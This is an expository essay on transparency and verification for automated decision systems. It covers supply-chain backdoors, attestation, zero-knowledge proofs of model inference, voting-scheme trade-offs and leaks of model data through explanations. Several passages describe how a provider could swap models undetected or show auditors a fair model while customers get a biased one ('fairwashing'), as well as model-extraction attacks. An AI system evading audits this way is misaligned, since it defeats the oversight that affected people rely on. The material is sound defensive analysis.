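Even if an entry in the bank's log names the registered model and the bank has published that model's source code and weights, this doesn't show which program the bank's servers ran when an application arrived. Published code is informative about a running service only if evidence links the two, and someone can substitute a different program at every step between them.

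### The xz backdoor

In early 2024 somebody made such a substitution in xz, a free data-compression program. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions, used it. Anyone could read xz's source code in a public repository. The project also released each version as a tarball, a single archive file from which Linux distributions build the program.

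Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, disclosed on 29 March that the two latest releases of xz contained a backdoor into ssh servers, the programs that let people log in to a computer remotely. The repository held most of the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files, but the line that started the backdoor's installation was only in the release tarballs. Malka explains that a program built from the repository therefore had no active backdoor. Someone who read all the source code in the public repository would have found two odd test files and nothing that used them.

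Freund found the backdoor because ssh logins on his machine had become slow, taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. No routine comparison of the tarball with the repository had caught it, and differences between the two were normal. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that C programmers commonly prepare release archives by hand, with slightly modified source code. Of roughly 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends, only 10 relied directly on the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository.

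### From source code to a logged binary

A build turns source code into a binary, the file a machine executes. Two builds of the same code often differ in details such as timestamps, so a different binary is not suspicious by itself. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. If outsiders rebuild the bank's scoring program and get the binary the bank distributes, they know the binary came from that source code. They still have to trust the source code and the tools that both they and the bank used.

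Reproducible builds would not have helped anyone who built xz from the tarball, because every rebuild would have reproduced the backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* recommends building directly from the repository or making the tarball itself reproducible too. The attacker would then have had to put the line that was only in the tarball into the repository, where other developers might have noticed it.

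Builders can also limit what each stage of a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) tested a tool called Foreman on the compromised release, with a rule that compilation must not open test files. Foreman flagged exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The researchers wrote the rule after the attack was known, but it is sensible for almost any program.

A learned model complicates this step because its weights come from training. A hash identifies the weights file, but reproducing the file means repeating the training, which takes a lot of computation and often gives slightly different weights. An auditor can therefore usually confirm that the bank used the registered weights, but not how the bank obtained them.

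The next step is to enter the hash of each released binary in a public log like the ones Certificate Transparency uses. The entry proves that the developer released that binary, and the developer cannot later remove or replace the entry unnoticed. This protects well against an attacker who wants to send one victim a special version. Users still have to trust that the log operator shows everyone the same log and that somebody examines the binaries.

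Signature logs such as the Sigstore project's probably would not have made the xz backdoor considerably harder to activate covertly, although *Human-Certified Module Repositories* argues that they would have. Freund thought the person who committed the malicious files was either directly involved or had a badly compromised system. In either case, the attacker could probably have signed and logged the release like any other.

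### Attestation and the client

A server may not be running the binary that was logged. Attestation addresses this with a chip that hashes the software as it loads. The chip signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The signature proves that the measurement came from a genuine chip.

The measurement has to cover more than the main program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose measurement includes the virtual machine, the permitted software containers, their startup commands and the storage attached to them. An attested program then checks the graphics processor, and the model starts only if that check succeeds. If the bank's measurement left out the weights file, it would identify the program that loaded the model but not the model itself.

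The auditor must also trust the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich forged attestation reports on AMD server processors, which let a malicious system pass as a trusted one. AMD published security guidance in April 2026. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* describes flaws in the reference code for another common type of security chip. Someone with privileged access could exploit these flaws to decrypt protected data. Both cases matter more for transparency than for ordinary secrecy, because the bank is the adversary and controls its own servers.

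Genuine attestation evidence can come from a different machine than the one receiving the client's data. SC Media UK reports that none of seven tested methods for tying attestation to a connection prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

The last link is a client that refuses to deal with unlogged software. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write its rule as

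$$A(B) = \mathrm{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \wedge m(B) \in \mathcal{L},$$

where $m(B)$ is the measurement of program $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log. The client sends data only if the attestation is valid and the measurement is in the log. This makes publication a condition of getting the data. Declined applicants have no such leverage over the bank, but the company that supplies credit histories does. It could release a history only to a server that attests to running a logged scoring program. The bank would then need a logged program to obtain the data, although the supplier would have to make sure that this program did not pass the data on to another one.

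### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built all of these links except reproducible builds. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. The servers must decrypt a request to process it, so encryption alone cannot keep the data from whoever controls the software.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires "verifiable transparency". Security researchers must be able to verify the system's privacy and security guarantees, and that the software in production is the software they inspected. Apple therefore logs the measurements of all code on the servers, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release.

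This comes close to transparency as defined here, since it specifies an observer and a fact. It also includes a deadline, because Apple promises to publish each binary within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore send data to software that outsiders have not yet been able to examine. But the log already contains the software's hash, so Apple cannot later publish an altered version without being caught.

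According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download each release, check the log's consistency, run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, and modify it to study its behaviour. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. However, it publishes source code only for certain components, and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers cannot reproduce the builds. Researchers can therefore identify the binary but cannot confirm that it came from the published source code.

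Dittmar and colleagues found discrepancies of the kind this gap allows. Devices prove that they are allowed to use the service by sending tokens that do not identify the user. The published code checks the signature on one type of token, yet the service accepted tokens whose signature the team had overwritten with zeros. The service also failed to check that two types of token belonged together, although Apple documents this check, and it accepted "one-time" tokens several times. Every request still needed a valid one-time token, and none of these tests gave the team access to other people's requests. The team also confirmed that Apple's devices use the documented protocol and that answers did not depend on earlier requests.

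Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used Apple's research environment to find a flaw in the software that sets up the servers, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple fixed the flaw in a later release. Outside inspection uncovered the flaw, but users could not have detected it through attestation, because the flawed software was Apple's genuine release.

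Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware involved. Attestation of components that could leak user data depends on at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's evidence should not be enough to pass. Husain and Nguyen point out that users must now trust more companies, firmware and supply chains.

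Some of this trust rests on ordinary auditing, because cryptography can show that a certified chip signed a measurement but not that the people who certified and installed the chip followed the rules. Apple says it commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

### Identity and behaviour

Husain and Nguyen tested how much a client learns from a valid attestation. They built two programs that process photographs, entered both in a log, and let a client apply the rule above. The first program only returned the processed picture, while the second also computed and kept a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a learned model to an example. Both passed the client's checks and returned identical files for all 27 photographs. The team could reconstruct each 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly from the 48 kilobytes that the second program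 kept for it.

The test ran on a small imitation of Apple's system, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps such data. The two programs had different measurements, so a client could have rejected the one that kept data if somebody had inspected the binaries and told the client which measurement belonged to which program. The result therefore counts against relying on the log and attestation alone, but not against combining them with competent inspection.

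Husain and Nguyen quote earlier work by Haldar and colleagues, who argued that attestation certifies which program is running, while any conclusion about its behaviour rests on trust in the vendor. In the bank's case, the auditor would have to establish separately that the registered program scores every application by the same rule and has no second model for special cases.

### Proving the computation

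Cryptography lets people check a result without trusting the machine that produced it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed a design for doing this and argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decisions to account.

In their design, the decision-maker first fixes a rule $f$ and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides its contents but prevents anyone from changing them later. With each decision, the decision-maker then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For applicant $i$, with input $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the statement is

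$$\exists f, r:\quad c = \mathrm{Com}(f,r) \ \wedge\ y_i = f(x_i).$$

Here $c$ is the published commitment and $r$ is a random number that keeps its contents hidden. A separate commitment can keep the input secret too. Since $c$ is the same for everybody, the proofs show that the decision-maker applied one rule, fixed in advance, to all applicants. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. A court or supervisory body can still order the decision-maker to reveal what $c$ contains.

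For a neural network, $f$ consists of millions or billions of weights. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, divides the proof by layers. Layer $\ell$ turns the numbers $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_\ell$ using its weights $W_\ell$, and its proof shows that

$$h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; W_\ell)$$

for the committed weights. Every layer's proof includes commitments to its input and output, and the verifier checks that each output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. A provider that switched models halfway through would have to prove a false statement about some layer or break a commitment. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Wang puts the chance of this at about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ for a network of 32 layers.

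Some functions in a neural network do not reduce to additions and multiplications, so NanoZK looks up their values in tables of 65,536 entries. The proof therefore covers a slightly rounded version of the model. In Wang's tests, the rounding did not measurably affect the quality of the model's predictions. The provider still sees the input, but this is not a problem for a bank, which has to read the application anyway.

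### What the proofs cost

Proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to do cryptographic work for each elementary step of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). For two systems, proving was compared with running the model and was between 10 and 1,000 times slower.

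The figures in the table come from different hardware and from proofs of somewhat different statements. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) covers the smallest model. The figures for zkGPT and zkLLM are the developers' own, as given in *Sable* (2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Proving time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 0.25 million | 14 seconds | Laptop |
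| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 seconds | 16-core processor |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | About 14 minutes | Projected from smaller tests, one layer after another |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 graphics processor |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | One graphics processor, not zero-knowledge |

The per-token figure for Sable is calculated from its reported proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's time, but part of the gain comes from newer hardware, and Sable does not yet hide the model's weights. Published times can also be hard to reproduce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a test of one layer with zkLLM's public code. The result implied about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, almost twice the time zkLLM's developers had reported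 for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The proofs are small. NanoZK's come to about 83 kilobytes for a model with 12 layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM's proof for a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.36 seconds to verify. Committing to the weights is a separate step, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that a developer does this only once, when publishing the model, and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

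Proving every reply of a busy chatbot would take too much computation, but a credit-scoring model may be much smaller. If each of its proofs took as long as one for nanoGPT, a single laptop could prove 1,000 decisions in just under four hours, well within the bank's thirty days.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to every intermediate value in the network. The verifier picks an output at random and traces a random path back to the input, checking each value along the path against the committed weights. Checking isolated values would work less well, because the differences between two models tend to appear in the late layers. The provider's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

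However, the guarantee is weaker. It mainly covers cases where someone substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently, and the evidence for it is experimental. A bank might escape detection if it altered its model slightly in a way that disadvantaged a small group. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal values.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses full cryptographic proofs for only a sample of a model's layers. It has applied this method to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run. In its main tests, the layers were chosen using the provider's sealed record, with no outside source of randomness. A dishonest provider could in principle keep altering the record until the sample missed the false layer, so an auditor should contribute some of the randomness.

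Anchuri and colleagues also warn of "fairwashing", in which a provider such as a bank uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one during audits. Proofs made only for the auditor's test applications would not prevent this. The bank has to commit to its real decisions before it knows which ones the auditor will check.

### Proofs and records

In *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, Hicks (2022) doubts that proofs of this kind are the right tool for people whom a system has harmed. A proof can show that the operator followed a fixed rule, but not whether the rule was good, and a judge who receives it learns little beyond "computer says yes". Nor does the proof show that the inputs were accurate. If a bank enters the wrong income, it can still prove that the model computed the score correctly from that figure.

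Hicks compares two proposals for overseeing official access to private data. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues propose that the authorities publish proofs that they followed the required procedures, along with some statistics. Hicks and colleagues propose recording each request for data in a log. Auditors could read all the entries, and individuals could read those about themselves. The proofs keep more information confidential than the log, but reveal little when officials have not followed the procedure. The log can show both that officials broke a rule and that the rule they followed was harmful.

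The Horizon scandal illustrates why proving that a program ran as written does not prove that its results are correct. The Post Office held the people who ran its branches liable for losses reported by its accounting system, Horizon, and prosecuted some of them. Courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had access to a log of known errors but did not disclose its contents, and individual defendants could not establish that the system was unreliable. Branch operators succeeded only when a group of them sued together and forced more disclosure. If the Post Office had been able to prove cryptographically that Horizon had executed its code exactly, the proof would have been valid even for balances that a bug in the code had falsified, and it would probably have made the defendants' position worse.

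Hicks also objects that an operator can prove that it complied, while a user may have no way to prove that it didn't. This is less of a problem if the operator must provide a proof for every decision by a set date. Auditors can detect a bad rule from records only if the records contain the right information. For example, an auditor could not discover from the bank's log that its model disadvantages women if the log did not record applicants' sex and the auditor could not obtain it elsewhere.

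The bank could combine the two methods by logging each application's full record for the auditor and attaching a proof that the registered model produced the score. The proof would prevent the bank from entering a false score, and the record would let the auditor look for patterns across thousands of correct scores.

### What the auditor learns about the bank

Suppose the bank has committed to its registered model and must log a proof for every declined application within thirty days. A valid proof shows that the registered model gives this score for this input. The bank could still have used another model that happened to give the same score. Attestation can rule this out if the auditor trusts the hardware, but the applicant would have received the same score either way.

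If the proof is missing on day thirty-one, the auditor knows that the bank broke its duty but not whether it used an unregistered model. The requirement must therefore treat a missing proof as itself a violation. The bank must also log a commitment to the input before it computes the score. Otherwise it could try several versions of an application and prove only the one whose result it preferred. A signature from the credit-history supplier would show that the bank had not altered the history, but not that the history was accurate. Loan officers' overrides need a separate record.

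With these additions, the auditor can establish which model scored which input. To learn why the model gave that score, the auditor also needs an explanation of the model's output. For example, a proof that the registered model declined an applicant is equally valid whether the deciding factor was her debts or her postcode.

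## How transparency supports and conflicts with other security properties

If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant which factor decided her case, the explanation may also help a competitor copy the bank's model. Such conflicts are hard to measure in lending, but researchers have proved several of them for elections. The requirements there are unusually strict, because anyone should be able to check the result while each person's vote stays secret.

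### Checking a tally without exposing the votes

A tally is universally verifiable if anyone can check it from public data. Electronic voting systems usually publish the data on a bulletin board, a public record of all the encrypted ballots. The encryption normally provides computational privacy, which protects votes from attackers with realistic computing power. Unconditional privacy would protect votes even from attackers with unlimited computing power.

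*On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* (Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, 2010) proves that a large class of elections cannot have both universal verifiability and unconditional privacy. Unconditional privacy here means only that the bulletin board adds nothing to what the tally reveals. The definition makes an exception for the tally because a unanimous result always reveals every vote.

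The attack that breaks it is a subtraction. Let $B$ be the bulletin board, $B_i$ the ballot of voter $i$, and $f$ the function that gives the tally for any board. The attacker removes one ballot, works out the tally of the rest and obtains the missing vote:

$$v_i = f(B) - f(B \setminus \{B_i\}).$$

Suppose Carla and two other people vote, with two votes in favour and one against. If the tally without Carla's ballot is two in favour and none against, Carla voted against.

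Ordinary outsiders cannot compute the tally of the shortened board, because only the election authorities have the key for computing tallies, and they publish a single tally with a proof that it is right. An attacker with unlimited computing power can search for a tally and a proof that fit the shortened board. Universal verifiability then helps the attacker confirm the result, because only the correct tally can pass the check for a given board.

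The theorem covers elections that count the votes for each candidate and whose public record shows who voted. It assumes that all communication between voters and authorities is public and that there are no physical aids such as tamper-resistant devices. The check must also work for any number of ballots, since otherwise the attacker could not apply it to the shortened board. The proof would fail if a valid board had to contain a ballot from every registered voter, although Chevallier-Mames and colleagues are not sure that a scheme with both properties would then exist. Such a rule would be impractical because one person could block the election by not voting.

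Some designs achieve part of the combination. A scheme that Ronald Cramer and colleagues published in 1996 hides votes unconditionally from other voters, but the authorities could open every ballot if they all colluded. Other schemes use blind signatures, which let an authority sign a ballot without seeing its contents. These schemes can hide votes unconditionally if voters have an anonymous channel, but such channels usually depend on encryption. The authority could also add ballots, so the tally is not universally verifiable.

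Most systems provide only computational privacy, and nobody knows on election day how long it will last. Anyone can copy the bulletin board and keep it until the encryption can be broken. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme under review by NIST, withdrew it after Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack. HAWK signs messages but does not encrypt them, so its failure exposed no votes. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan calls some of the speculation about AI breaking cryptography overblown. But a ballot may have to stay secret for a lifetime, and few assumptions about what attackers can compute have lasted that long.

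The bank should expect the same subtraction attack on its statistics. Suppose it agreed to prove how many applicants it had declined in any group a reader chose. A reader could ask about a group with and without one person and learn whether the bank had declined her. The reader would not need unusual computing power, because the bank would do the calculation. To prevent this, the bank could fix a few large, non-overlapping groups in advance and prove the totals only for those.

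### Receipts

A voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, and someone who threatens her can demand the proof. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot produce such proof. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues prove that a universally verifiable system cannot be receipt-free unless private channels are available.

If every message is public, a voter's ballot can depend only on her identity $V_i$, her vote $v_i$, a random number $r_i$ that she keeps private, and public data $P_i$:

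$$B_i = h(V_i, v_i, r_i, P_i).$$

Universal verifiability requires that the ballot determine the vote. The voter can therefore give $r_i$ to a buyer, who can recompute the ballot without special computing power and compare it with the one on the board. A private exchange between the voter and the authorities would prevent this check, because the buyer would no longer see everything that went into the ballot. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues consider private channels unrealistic for practical protocols, but note that a voting booth makes coercion easy to resist.

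They suggest choosing between lasting privacy and receipt-freeness according to the election. A national election needs lasting privacy, while large-scale vote buying would be hard to hide. Receipt-freeness matters more in a company's board vote, because people can often infer the large shareholders' choices from the result anyway, and someone who holds 40 per cent of the shares may be tempted to buy the missing 10 per cent of the votes.

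### Privacy that depends on verification

Vote privacy depends on verifiability, even though verifiability has so far looked like a threat to it. Cortier and Lallemand (2018) prove in *Voting* that a system cannot have computational privacy without individual verifiability, which in their proof means that the result includes the votes of all honest voters.

Their example is a simple system in which voters encrypt their votes and send them to a server. The server passes the ballots to officials, who hold the key and announce the result. The server cannot decrypt the ballots, but its operator can still find out how Alice voted. If 20 people vote, the server can keep her ballot and replace the other 19 with its own, ten in favour and nine against. If the officials then announce eleven in favour and nine against, Alice voted in favour.

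Replacing almost every ballot is more realistic at small polling stations, and Cortier and Lallemand point out that some have as few as 20 voters. Their general proof shows that an attacker who can change an honest vote without detection can use this to break privacy. The proof applies to systems without anonymous channels and requires the same trust assumptions for privacy and verifiability. It implies that voters who cannot trust a server to count their votes cannot trust it with their privacy. Cortier and Lallemand therefore criticise French rules that required electronic voting to provide privacy but not verifiability.

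Earlier researchers proved that the well-known voting systems Helios and Civitas protect privacy, but they did not model the voters' checks. They could leave the checks out because they assumed an honest ballot box, which stores every honest voter's ballot unaltered. Helios and Civitas are designed to protect privacy even if the ballot box is dishonest, so the proofs covered only part of the intended privacy guarantee.

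The finding that computational privacy requires individual verifiability does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns unconditional privacy. Cortier and Lallemand add that unconditional privacy is also incompatible with their form of individual verifiability. But unconditional privacy is stronger than computational privacy, so it would also require individual verifiability. Wherever both results apply, a designer could not get unconditional privacy even by giving up verifiability.

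The attack becomes harder as an election grows. Pankova and Willemson, in *Relations between Privacy, Verifiability, Accountability and Coercion-Resistance in Voting Protocols*, note that dropping a single ballot among many reveals little about the others. They calculate how many ballots an attacker must manipulate for the attack to work even if the authorities announce only the winner. With 20 honest voters, an attacker who can tell which ballot is Alice's could drop ten others and add ten copies of hers. Eleven of the 20 ballots would then match hers, so her candidate would win. With a million voters, he would have to replace half a million ballots.

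The bank could expose its customers in a similar way. Suppose it sent encrypted income records through a supplier to a statistics office that published only the total. If the supplier could replace records unnoticed, it could swap all but one customer's record for invented ones, then subtract the invented incomes from the total to learn that customer's income. Checking that every genuine record had arrived would protect the customer's privacy as well as the accuracy of the statistics.

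### Checks that miss a fraud

An election result can be wrong even if voters can check that their own ballots are on the bulletin board and anyone can check that the published ballots add up to the result. *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2011) shows this with an attack on ThreeBallot, a voting scheme by Ronald Rivest. Many researchers had assumed that these two checks were enough to guarantee a correct result.

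In ThreeBallot, each voter fills in three slips that list the same candidates. She marks her favourite on two slips and every other candidate on one. A machine checks the slips, prints a random number on each and gives her a copy of one as a receipt. The receipt does not prove how she voted, because the same slip could belong to a vote for any candidate. The election authorities later publish all the slips in random order. Each candidate's result is their number of marks minus the number of voters, since every voter gives every candidate at least one mark.

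Voters can look for their receipts among the published slips. If nobody knows which slips voters chose as receipts, each altered slip has a one-in-three chance of being a receipt. According to the usual argument, altering 20 slips would therefore go unnoticed with probability $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03 per cent.

That argument fails when some voters are accomplices. Suppose an honest voter supports A, and an accomplice casts a valid vote for B. The accomplice takes the slip marked for A as her receipt and tells the bulletin board's operator its number. The operator then replaces that slip with one marked for B.

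| | Marks for A | Marks for B | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After the replacement | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

After the fraud, only the accomplices' receipts fail to match, and the accomplices will not complain. Küsters and colleagues give the example of an election with 101 voters, ten of them accomplices. Sixty honest voters choose A and 31 choose B. The ten accomplices also vote for B, so the correct result is 60 to 41 for A, but the fraud changes it to 51 to 50 for B. Every honest voter can check her receipt and recompute the result without noticing the fraud. An audit of the paper slips could expose it, but there may be no audit if nobody complains.

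Küsters and colleagues also calculate the exact risk of detection. With $m$ accomplices and a probability $p$ that an honest voter checks her receipt, the chance of changing $s$ votes unnoticed is close to

$$\left(1-\frac{p}{3}\right)^{s-\min(s,m)},$$

provided there are enough honest votes to change. For up to $m$ votes the exponent is zero, so there is no risk. With ten accomplices and every honest voter checking, a fraud involving 20 votes succeeds about 1.7 per cent of the time.

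Another version of ThreeBallot improves privacy by making the receipt statistically independent of the voter's choice. In the formula for this version, $p/6$ replaces $p/3$, and the same fraud succeeds about 16 per cent of the time. Küsters and colleagues found that this version is also less resistant to coercion than the original.

They therefore recommend a single requirement for the whole election, that a verifier should accept a wrong published result with at most a small, stated probability. The bank's auditor needs a similar requirement. Even if all applicants found their own records in the bank's log and the published approval rates matched the log exactly, the rates could be false if the bank had altered the records of applicants who had agreed not to complain.

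### Alarms and evidence that give something away

Even a reliable check can help an attacker. Pankova and Willemson describe a coercer who orders a group of voters to spoil the count, for example by submitting malformed ballots that each contain several votes. If the system reliably detects such ballots and announces the problem, the coercer learns whether the group obeyed. They prove that strong verifiability and strong coercion-resistance are incompatible when voters can spoil the count in this way and the coercer sees the result of the check. In a real election, other people may spoil ballots by accident, which makes the announcement weaker evidence that the group obeyed.

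Identifying the culprit can also reduce privacy. Suppose a voter says that a machine failed to respond when she tried to vote, while the machine's operator says she never tried. To decide who is right, a judge needs a witness or a communication channel whose use neither side can deny. This evidence reveals at least that she took part, even if it does not reveal her choice. Similarly, an applicant who accuses the bank of leaving her out of its log has to show that she applied for a loan. She may be willing to tell the auditor this but not her employer, so the requirement should specify who may see the evidence in a dispute.

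### What explanations reveal about a model

Explanations of learned models cause some of the same problems. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an inherent tension between giving access to models for transparency and protecting confidential data. Attackers can infer sensitive information even from a model they can only query, and explanations give them more information in each reply.

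Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that consist of a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the score would change with a small change in each input. A simple scoring rule shows why this is risky. If the bank computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

from 30 facts about an applicant, the rule has 31 unknown numbers, namely 30 weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Someone who sees only scores needs 31 well-chosen applications to work them out. The gradient of this rule is $w$ itself, so a single score with its explanation is enough.

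Milli and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer, whose units stay inactive until the input crosses a boundary. The gradient is constant between boundaries and jumps when the input crosses one, and each jump reveals the weights of one unit. The number of queries their method needs grows with the number of hidden units but not with the number of inputs. In their experiments, reconstruction from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions alone.

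Later work found similar leaks in counterfactual explanations, such as "The bank would have lent to you if your debts had been €2,000 lower." Each explanation gives an attacker a point close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that attackers can use such points to make accurate copies of models with few queries.

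Explanations can also leak information about training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of information about membership, meaning whether a particular person's record was in the training set. For the bank's model, membership would show that the person had borrowed from the bank before. Training tends to push the records it uses away from the decision boundary, so the model's output changes less when their inputs vary, and this shows in the gradient. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel built membership inference attacks from counterfactual explanations, using the distance between a person's record and the suggested alternative.

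The bank's interest in hiding its model is commercial, and a legislator may decide that applicants' interest in an explanation outweighs it. Past borrowers have a stronger claim to confidentiality, because they gain nothing from explanations the bank gives to others. The conflict is smaller if the transparency requirement specifies who receives which information. The auditor could receive full gradients under a duty of confidentiality, while each applicant receives one explanation of her own case. The bank would still have to limit repeated applications, because an attacker could use them to collect explanations.

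### What hiding a defence is worth

Some disclosures may make a model easier to fool. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model misclassify it. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the change on their own substitute model, then submits the altered input to the real one. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) examined whether knowing if the target has a defence against such changes helps the attacker. They ran nine attacks with 181 image classifiers, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets.

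On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the targets' error rates under the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Without an attack, the undefended targets misclassified 24.22 per cent of the images and the defended ones 28.34 per cent.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
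|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the defender a low one. If the defender has to announce her choice first, she should choose a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If she can keep her choice secret, she does better by using an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, at random. The attacker then gets the same error rate from either substitute:

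$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 30.01 \approx 0.2153 \times 34.84 + 0.7847 \times 36.41 \approx 36.07.$$

In this case, transparency makes the defender do 0.34 percentage points worse. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for every attack on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. With transparency, the defender did worse in 11 of the 18 combinations, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and no worse in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, transparency made the defender do 0.18 points worse on ImageNet and no worse on CIFAR-10.

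Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but the game shows this only when a transparent defender must commit to one kind of model. She could instead announce that she uses an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time and keep each random choice secret. The attacker would gain nothing from the announcement because, as calculated above, both of his options would still lead to 36.07 per cent. Only the individual choices need to stay secret, much as Kerckhoffs wanted to protect the key and not the cipher.

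In the game, the quality of the defences is also fixed and no outsider can find a flaw and suggest a repair, so revealing a choice can only help the attacker or make no difference. The experiments cover only image classifiers, which work with different data from a credit-scoring model. Finally, the study concerns what attackers learn. If the bank told only its auditor how it defends its model, the attacker's options would stay the same.

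### The case for outside scrutiny

Security researchers favour openness mainly for the benefits that the game leaves out. Hall and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the published attack. Secrecy leaves the flaw in place for anyone who finds it independently. Publication pressures the developers to repair it and helps other designers avoid the same mistake.

Researchers have also developed ways to limit the harm from publishing flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developers privately and publishes after a delay, so they have time to fix the flaw. Many organisations also pay outsiders to report flaws. The Block reports that 21 cryptography researchers have formed a group to advise on disclosing breaks in cryptographic schemes. One of them, Chris Peikert, wants AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Such reports would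 show how much testing a scheme has survived.

HAWK and ThreeBallot both support the case for openness. HAWK's design was open to review, and its designers withdrew it while NIST was still considering it. Outsiders found the flaw in ThreeBallot because they could analyse its published rules. Fenaux and colleagues' study used publicly available models and attacks, and showed that earlier tests had underestimated the danger to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended substitute model raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points.

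This evidence also has weaknesses. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of what the security community knows about openness is folklore, with few written records. Successful disclosures do not show how often attackers benefited from published designs. Hall and colleagues also cite Bruce Schneier's warning that open source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix flaws promptly. The xz backdoor got into official releases even though anyone could read the project's source code.

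The case for secrecy is strongest for choices that change often and that nobody needs to review in advance. An auditor should not announce which files she will open next, and a bank need not reveal which of several fraud checks it will apply to a given application. Secrecy is harder to justify when the design of either procedure has a lasting flaw, because it hides the flaw from people who would report it as well as from those who would exploit it.

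### Records that survive

An auditor cannot rely on records that the bank can alter unnoticed. Append-only logs prevent this, but they can conflict with people's right to have errors corrected or data deleted. The bank can correct an error by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. To allow deletion, it can log only a commitment to the record, and store the record and the commitment's random number elsewhere. After it deletes both, the log still shows that a record existed but not what it contained. The auditor can then no longer check that record, so the rules must specify when the bank may delete records.

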